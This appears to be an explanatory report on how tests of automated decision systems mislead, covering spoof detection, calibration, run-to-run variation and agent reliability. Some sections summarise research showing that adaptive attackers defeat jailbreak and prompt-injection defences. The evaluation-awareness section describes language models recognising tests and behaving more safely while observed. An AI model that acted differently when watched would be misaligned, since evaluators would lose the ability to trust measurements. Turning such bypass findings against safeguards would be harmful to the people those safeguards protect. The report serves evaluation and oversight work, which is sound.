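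An overall miss rate isn't very informative when the attacker chooses the type of spoof. NIST's impersonation test had 1,417 photos and 619 spoofs of the harder type. A system that caught all the photos and missed 13% of the harder spoofs would miss 4% overall, but an attacker who used only the harder type would get through 13% of the time. The choice of impostor matters too. In a later test for the US Department of Homeland Security, the median face-matching system wrongly accepted demographically similar impostors about 11 times as often as random ones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

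The department also tested spoof detection. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of twelve systems that require no action from the user met the limit for missed spoofs. That system missed 1.7% of spoofs, which gives an attacker an even chance of getting through within about 40 independent tries. One system that requires user action missed none, but it rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly more than the test allowed.

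NIST ran the algorithms on stored images, so no attacker could try something different after a rejection. NIST also didn't test attacks that feed a fake image directly into the system instead of showing it to the camera.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences for language models against attackers who could adapt. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants text that redirects a model working for somebody else. Prompt injection is a concern for any agency whose software reads documents that claimants send in.

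Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which had stopped almost every attack in their original evaluations. They chose a search method suited to each defence and gave it plenty of computing power, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They also held a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

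Neither the 90% nor the original near-zero figures predict how many fraudulent claims would get past such a defence. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a capable attacker could beat each defence, not how much effort it would take, and some of their attacks assumed more access to the model than an ordinary claimant has. The near-zero figures cover only attacks already written for other systems.

An attacker can adapt to a defence without full access to the model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines an adaptive attacker as one who knows how a defence works but can't see inside the model, and allows that attacker up to ten rounds of queries. It also cites Zhan and colleagues, who got past all eight prompt-injection defences they tested. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that adaptive jailbreaks beat both of the fixed defences it tested,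 and attributes this to attackers learning from each refusal while the defence stays the same.

### The emissions defeat device

A test can also mislead if the system behaves differently while being tested, even when nobody tampers with the inputs. The best-known engineering case is Volkswagen's. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the US with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

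Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulator's violation notice, which lists steering wheel position, speed and air pressure among the software's inputs. These closely tracked the official test procedure.

The laboratory readings were accurate, but more of them would not have helped, because the cars' emissions depended on the conditions that distinguish a test from ordinary driving. A week after its first violation notice, EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices. Such screening is most useful when the manufacturer can't predict the test conditions.

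### Language models that recognize evaluations

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a language model might behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Its training text can include descriptions of evaluations, and test scenarios often look artificial. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published experiments on whether this awareness affects covert actions, which a model hides from the people it works for. The rate of covert actions changed when the researchers added or removed passages about being tested in the reasoning that models write before acting, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The paper also reports that models that mention being tested often behave more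 safely.

Later measurements of how often models recognize tests depend heavily on the method. *A Model Organism* cites a comparison of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after the interaction whether it had been a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. But the rate at which they mentioned the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that awareness had declined.

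*EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound for this reason. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which nine leading models told tests from real use with AUCs of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 when the transcripts showed a model carrying out tasks. Those figures are approximate, because *EvalDetectBench* found that scores also depend on how researchers phrase the question and which model produced the transcripts.

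Other researchers look for awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six models. The classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in every model, with an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that it affects what they do.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases but never when it recognises a test, and it never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 45.5% of tests, testers will measure a rate of about 0.55%, so the real rate is nearly twice the measured one. If it recognises 90%, the real rate is ten times the measured one. The gap would be smaller if recognition only reduced the misbehaviour, or if the model could identify a test when asked but didn't otherwise consider whether it was being tested.

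There is good evidence that some models can often recognise a test and that this can change their behaviour. How much worse they behave in real use is still unknown, and finding out would require measurements on real cases. Not every automated decision system has this problem. An ordinary credit-scoring formula, for example, gives the same score for the same inputs whether or not anyone is testing it.

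### Certified bounds and red-teaming

A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no change within a defined set can alter a decision. For a simple score, the proof is arithmetic. If a credit score rises by 2 points for every $100 of savings, and applicants can inflate their savings by at most $1,000, they can gain at most 20 points. An applicant who is 25 points short can't get approved that way, however many times they try. The proof holds even if the system can recognise a test, because it covers every input in the set.

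But the bound doesn't cover an applicant who inflates their savings by $1,500 or forges a payslip. For image software, certificates typically cover small changes to the pixels, and a silicone mask changes far more than that. A decision can also be certified as stable and still be wrong. With a language model that reads claim letters, it is hard to define the set of changes an opponent might make, and harder to prove anything about all of them.

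In red-teaming, people deliberately try to break a system using any method they can think of. A single successful attack proves that the defence can fail and may show the developer what to fix. Failed attacks are harder to interpret. If 500 attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence, but only for similar attempts by similarly skilled people. At a rate of 0.6%, an opponent with 200 independent tries would still have a 70% chance of getting through.

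*TriShieldRAG* (2026), which tests a layered defence for language models that look things up in a collection of documents, acknowledges this limit. The defence was considerably weaker against an adaptive attack than fixed tests had suggested, but the paper calls that attack minimal and doesn't claim to have found the worst case. It adds that an improved detector might survive this attacker and still fail against the next one.

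Red-teaming also takes place in a test setting, which a language model may recognise. The result becomes less informative over time because opponents keep learning after the exercise ends. An insurer that tests its fraud software only once, before launch, has no evidence about the methods that people work out from the claims refused in the first year.

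## Variation between runs and between wordings

The tests in the earlier sections score each case as right or wrong, as if the system would always give the same answer to that case. A system built on a language model may refuse a claim on Monday and approve an identical one on Tuesday, even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. It may also change its decision when a claimant words the same facts differently.

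### Why identical inputs get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which the leading token has a 64% chance of being picked at a temperature of 1 and an 87% chance at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software normally takes the token with the highest score.

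Even when a model always picks the highest-scoring token, its output often varies between runs. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 on a computer, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. The scores for one person's claim can therefore depend very slightly on how busy the service is. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

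The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation between runs to batching. It ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to the forum summary *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect in small open models. They compared 32,640 token choices made by one model when it processed each text alone and in batches of 32. The choice changed 62 times, or 0.19%, always where the top two scores were nearly tied. Processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the differences. If such changes were independent, a 500-token answer would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one. In a separate test on maths word problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere depending on the batch.

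Many of these differences are harmless changes of phrasing, but some affect the result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Such differences matter more when an agent acts on the model's output. Hydari and Iqbal point out that only a few tokens separate a command to look up a customer's order from a command to escalate the dispute.

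Operators can prevent the batching effect by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, or by using more precise numbers, but either can roughly double the computation required. An agency that rents a model from a vendor usually can't make either change. Even a perfectly repeatable model may give a different answer if the vendor updates it or a database it uses changes.

A quick check for repeatability can mislead too. In one model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, using batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of steps when texts were 384 tokens long, but at none when they were 512 tokens long. A tester who used only the longer texts would have missed the problem.

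### At least one success, or success every time

There are two common ways to summarize repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Pass@k, like a demo with retakes, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This suits a programmer who can run automatic checks on eight attempts and keep one that works, but it is much less useful when nobody can tell which attempt was right. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a study in which ten agents could not reliably identify which of several attempts had solved the task.

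Pass^k is usually more relevant to decisions about people. If eight families submit identical claims to a system that succeeds in 90% of runs overall, pass^8 is the chance that all eight get the right decision.

| | Every task fails in a random tenth of runs | The same tenth of tasks always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

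A test that runs each task once gives both systems the same score.

Real systems fall somewhere between failing on the same tasks every time and failing at random. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports on an agent built on GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its single-run success rate was 50% and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was about 33%. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.4%.

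Random failures and fixed failures need different safeguards. If failures are random, an agency can run each case several times before acting and compare the answers. For a yes-or-no decision at 90% accuracy, the majority of three independent runs is right 97% of the time, and the majority of five 99%. Staff can review the cases where the runs disagree. Repeated runs don't help with fixed failures, because they all give the same wrong answer. The agency has to find out what the failing cases have in common, such as a handwritten form, and repair the software or send those cases to a person.

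Random failures are harder to investigate. If a family complains and an official reruns the claim, the system will give the right decision nine times out of ten, and the official may conclude that nothing went wrong. The agency therefore needs a record of the original run. Fixed failures are easy to reproduce, but they affect the same kind of people every time, and applying again won't help them.

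Making the software repeatable means that a failure that happened only on some runs will now happen on every run or none, but it doesn't necessarily make failures rarer. It also removes the disagreement between runs that could have warned staff that a case was borderline.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

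The researchers ran each task five times, at temperature zero if the model supported it. They also had another model reword each instruction in five ways, injected faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools and data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model checked the records for rule violations, such as failing to verify a customer's identity.

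| Dimension | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, steps and costs were similar over five runs | Low outcome consistency in every model |
| Robustness | Accuracy after rewordings, faults and format changes, relative to normal accuracy | Close to the maximum for faults and formats, uneven for rewordings |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matched the success rate, and whether it was higher for successes than for failures | A better match in recent models; better separation of successes from failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
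| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in recent models |

Their overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although accuracy rose on both. They suggest that τ-bench is easier to handle consistently because it offers the agent fewer possible actions.

For outcome consistency, they took the share of successful runs p̂ for each task and averaged

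(2p̂ − 1)².

A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A task that fails all five times also scores 1, so a high score isn't good in itself. Smaller models often scored at least as high as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but weaker models presumably also score higher because they fail some tasks every time.

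Agents coped well with broken tools but, surprisingly, less well with a change of wording. Rewording had a greater effect on GAIA, where an agent that reads a request slightly differently may run a different web search and base all its later steps on the results. This matters for any office that deals with the public, because claimants don't know which phrasing the developer tested. Software that always gives the same output for the same input doesn't solve this problem, since a reworded claim is a different input.

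The robustness score may understate the problem because it compares only average accuracy. Suppose an agent is given ten tasks and solves tasks 1 to 8 with the original wording, but tasks 3 to 10 after a rewording. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so it gets a perfect robustness score, even though the rewording changed the outcome of four tasks.

On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Serious violations were rare, but with so few tasks the study could easily have missed dangerous behaviour that occurs once in a thousand cases.

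The small number of tasks also makes it hard to compare models. With 26 tasks, each one is worth nearly 4 points of accuracy, and an agent with 80% accuracy has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step) per benchmark, that the language model that judged safety can make mistakes, and that their choice of measures was partly subjective. They add that using zero temperature may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy. The finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy is therefore better supported than any ranking of similar models.

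### Whether accuracy makes consistency redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate system would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that consistency is still worth measuring because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The range of possible pass^8 values at each level of accuracy shows how much consistency matters. If runs are independent, pass^8 is lowest when every task fails equally often and highest when each task either always succeeds or always fails.

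| Success rate in a single run | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

At a 90% success rate, the chance that eight identical claims will all get the right decision depends heavily on the pattern of failures, but at 99.9% the pattern hardly affects the result. The objection therefore holds for very accurate systems, but only if they are that accurate on the cases and wordings that real people bring. A system might get 99% on a benchmark's own phrasing and much less on other phrasings.

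Even when a system is 99% accurate, an agency with many cases needs to know whether the remaining errors vary between runs or recur every time, because rerunning claims catches only those that vary.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

How capable a system looks depends heavily on the success rate a buyer requires. METR expresses capability as a time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs an agent on each task six times. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

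Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. The model can therefore handle two working days of work if the buyer accepts one failure in two, but only a morning's work if the buyer accepts one in five.

Both numbers are rough. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the 80% figure comes second-hand from a news site. The method seems fairly stable. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

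One failure in five is still far too many for most high-stakes decisions. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, with 50% at 16 hours and 80% at three hours, it reaches 95% at about 27 minutes and 99% at about four minutes. This rough estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, so the true values could be very different, but the horizon clearly shrinks fast as the required success rate rises.

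The other two horizons have very similar trends, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study. A benefits office also can't use a horizon measured on software tasks to judge how long or complicated a claim the agent can handle.

### How companies restrict their agents

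Companies often limit how many steps an agent takes and what it can access. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports on a survey of 86 systems in pilot or regular use and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. If any mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has an 82% chance of completing a ten-step task and a 36% chance of completing a fifty-step one. A review of 27 papers on agent failures by Albayaydh and colleagues found that failures increase disproportionately as tasks get longer.

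Sixteen of the 20 teams used a workflow they had laid out in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the plan. Other teams let an agent make changes only in an isolated copy of the system, where rule-based checks had to pass before the changes took effect.

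Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade had broken their workflows. So upgrading to a more capable model can make a product less reliable, at least until the team has adjusted and retested it.

The survey is consistent with the finding that reliability improved more on τ-bench, with its limited set of actions, than on GAIA. But it can't show that the restrictions made these agents reliable, because it relied on reports from practitioners, many of them from the researchers' own professional networks, and didn't compare restricted agents with similar unrestricted ones. The proportions may also have changed since 2025.

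Of the practitioners who answered a question about evaluation, 74% said they relied on people to check outputs, and three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own. All the interviewed teams that used a language model as a judge combined it with human review. On some of these teams, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, experts would never see an error that the judge confidently approved.

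## Confidence scores and the errors they fail to mark

A confident error is a wrong output with a high confidence score or an assured tone. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that such errors are more dangerous than hedged ones because they give the reader no cue to check.

### Where the score comes from

A classifier, which is a program that sorts cases into categories, calculates a raw score z for each category. It usually converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

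probability of category k = e^(z_k) / (the sum of e^z over all categories).

In a system that uses the softmax formula to turn scores into probabilities, the confidence is the highest of those probabilities. For example, if "approve" scores 3 and "refuse" scores 0, the system approves a loan with about 95% confidence. The formula makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but it doesn't compare them with what happened to past borrowers, so the 95% may not match how often such decisions are right.

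A developer can look up the probability a language model gave to the token "approve", though many commercial services don't disclose it. Asking the model how sure it is works with any service, but ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, caution that the reply may partly reflect the wording of the request. A developer can also count how often repeated runs agree, though a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

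### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 out of 100 decisions made with 80% confidence are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n decisions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

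ECE = sum over bins of (decisions in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a system makes 600 decisions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 88% of them right, then makes another 400 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.06. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the analyst uses.

A system can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores don't help identify its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for right and wrong answers. Discrimination is the ability to separate the two. The usual measure is an AUC, here the probability that a randomly drawn correct decision has a higher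 confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one.

| Out of 1,000 decisions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% on all of them | 99% on 800, 54% on 200 |
| Correct decisions | 900 | 792 + 108 = 900 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUC of the confidence score | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Errors a person finds by reviewing the 200 least confident | about 20 (all are tied, so any 200 will do) | 92 |

Calibration is also an average over people. If System A is right on 95% of claims from employees and 70% of claims from the self-employed, who make up a fifth of claimants, it is right 90% of the time overall and has an ECE of 0. But its 90% confidence is 20 points too high for the self-employed.

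A score can also be badly calibrated and still help distinguish successes from failures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. On the 87 that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or about 10%. Its estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%).

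That AUC is imprecise because it is based on only nine successes. The design also favours overconfidence, because the model chose the problems on which its own estimates were high. A mathematician could still use the ranking to decide what to try first, but an insurer that treated "62%" as a probability would set aside the wrong amount of money.

### Deciding only when confident

In selective prediction, the system decides a case if its confidence passes a threshold and hands the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Researchers have studied this "reject option" since the 1970s. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), early work looked for the best threshold given the cost of each rejection. El-Yaniv and Wiener later studied the trade-off between risk and coverage directly,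 because that cost is often hard to quantify.

Raising the confidence threshold means the system decides fewer cases, and it lowers the error rate among them only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that picks the threshold for a chosen error rate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the method could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while deciding almost 60% of the cases. That test counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the system's top five guesses, which is more lenient than most real decisions allow.

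Withholding low-confidence answers to reduce errors can also discard many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers, because the AUC of its confidence was only 0.71. With an AUC of 0.85, about 28% of correct answers would be discarded, and the share falls below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or more. They found that published AUCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

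Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and the agency automatically accepts the 9,000 with the highest confidence.

| | Decisions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Sent to a person | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The score is useful because a tenth of the cases contains 64% of the errors. But the other 180 errors have high confidence scores, and nobody will look at them unless the agency audits the decisions it has accepted. If it checks 100 of those at random, the chance of finding no errors is 0.98^100, or about 13%, and an agency that found none might conclude that the threshold had removed the problem.

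If an audit of 100 decisions finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate at probably below 3%, which still allows 270 errors. At a 2% error rate, auditors would need to check about 150 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and about 2,300 to measure the rate to within half a percentage point. Reviewing more low-confidence cases doesn't help detect or measure these errors.

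### Why errors can come with high confidence

Ordinary training tends to push confidence up. For each training case, the classifier is penalized by −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct category. Even when it gets nearly every training case right, it can still reduce the penalty by raising p from 95% to 99%. Guo and colleagues observed this effect in a 110-layer image network, whose error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its probabilities got worse. They concluded that the networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but less well calibrated.

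Unfamiliar inputs can make overconfidence much worse. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studied a common type of neural network whose output is made up of linear pieces. Far enough from the training data in any direction, a single piece applies, so the raw scores normally grow in proportion to the distance. If two categories score 2 and 1, the confidence is 73%. Ten times as far out, the scores are about 20 and 10, and the confidence is 99.995%.

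If a lender's new form recorded incomes in cents instead of dollars, its software would read each income as a hundred times too large, often far above any in its training data, and might still be almost certain about every applicant. With images, confidence can't grow indefinitely because pixel values have a maximum, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, but it can still be very high.

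Wrong labels in the training data cause confident errors on familiar cases. Suppose clerks refused 95% of claims from a group of people who were all entitled to benefits. A model trained on those records would refuse such claims with about 95% confidence. It would appear well calibrated when tested on more of the same records, although all these refusals would be wrong. Language models can similarly reproduce errors in their training text.

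Language models also learn to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes this to how developers train and grade them. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this scoring. The paper also shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and less so afterwards.

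A model would make some errors even if its training text contained none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Their argument builds on the Good-Turing estimate. They don't consider such errors inevitable in a finished product, because the product can decline to answer.

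Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure loses a point on average by answering.

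Announcing the penalty doesn't seem to work. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer, and they still hardly ever declined to answer. Changing the training works better. *KARL* (2026) rewarded models for abstaining on questions beyond their knowledge, which cut the hallucination rate by 38.6% in Llama 3.1 and 20.3% in Qwen 2.5, both older open models. Accuracy rose slightly.

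Yona and colleagues doubt that incentives are the whole explanation. They suspect that models lack the information to separate their errors cleanly from their knowledge, in which case abstaining more will always mean withholding some correct answers. The *KARL* results suggest that models don't yet fully use the information they have. But with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85, better incentives alone probably won't eliminate confident errors.

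Yona and colleagues would rather have a model answer and express its doubts than stay silent. That suits a chatbot better than a benefits system, where a hedged answer amounts to a referral because somebody still has to decide the claim.

### Calibration and abstention in recent models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state their confidence. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The measure was the Brier score, which is the average of

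(confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875.

Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but that is only one person. Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.16.

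Confidence scores marked errors less well in a test that more closely resembles an automated decision. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-6-sol judged whether each of 9,852 texts contained a particular kind of error. Its average confidence was 16 percentage points higher than its accuracy. It reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, and these included 69% of its wrong decisions. Reviewing the other 12% would therefore have covered only 31% of the wrong decisions, compared with 64% from reviewing a tenth of the cases in the benefits example.

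Liu and colleagues also tested five "decision models", which choose from fixed verdicts and return a probability for each. Four were overconfident by only 4 to 12 points, and the fifth, gpt-6-luna, by 18. One model, clef, made just 10% of its errors at a confidence of 90% or more, but it was that confident on only a quarter of its decisions. None discriminated very well between correct and incorrect decisions, with average AUCs of 0.67 to 0.73. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that better calibration in recent agents didn't always bring better discrimination.

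Models have improved at avoiding wrong answers to factual questions. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as law, health and business. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets zero for declining, and the total runs from −100 to 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero at first, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Artificial Analysis later gave GPT-6 Astra 44 on the same version of the test.

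Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54. The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among responses that aren't correct. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* put this rate at 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the older questions, so the model nearly always guessed when it didn't know. The rate for Gemini 4 Argon is 4% on the revised questions.

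A model can get a low rate by declining to answer many questions. Argon's net score isn't among the three highest, which start at 46, so it probably answers no more than about half the questions correctly and leaves most of the rest unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, with 68% correct, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 69% of those it doesn't answer correctly. Fable would be more useful to someone who checks every answer, while Argon would be more useful to an office that acts on answers without checking them.

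A model can decline more often without giving fewer correct answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama gave wrong descriptions of 30% and Gemma of 59%, because Llama declined more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which may be too many for a product people rely on.

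### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy is recalibration. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend, divides the raw scores by a single number chosen to fit a set of labelled cases. Dividing by 2 turns the scores of 3 and 0 in the loan example into 1.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 95% to 82%. The same category still has the highest score, so accuracy doesn't change. With only two categories, the ranking of cases by confidence doesn't change either. If the benefits agency kept automating 9,000 decisions, it would accept the same 180 errors, though it would have a better idea of how many to expect.

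Recalibration depends on future cases resembling the labelled ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse under distribution shift. In Liu and colleagues' study, the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence among the decision models, and the choice of model for only 15%. A vendor's calibration figure may therefore reflect the vendor's test cases more than the product.

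Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee by letting the system return more than one answer. An agency might take 999 labelled claims and, for each, record 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It then takes the 950th lowest of these numbers, which might be 0.8. For each new claim, the system returns every answer with a model probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 20%. If the model rates a claim 70% valid and 30% fraudulent, the system returns both answers and a person decides. If the split is 90% to 10%, it returns only "valid".

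The set of answers will include the correct one at least 95% of the time on average, however poor the model is, though a poor model will return both answers more often. The guarantee requires the new claims and the 999 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. A new form, a new region or claimants who have learned the rule would violate this condition. If the old labels are wrong, the guarantee applies to the recorded answer rather than the true one.

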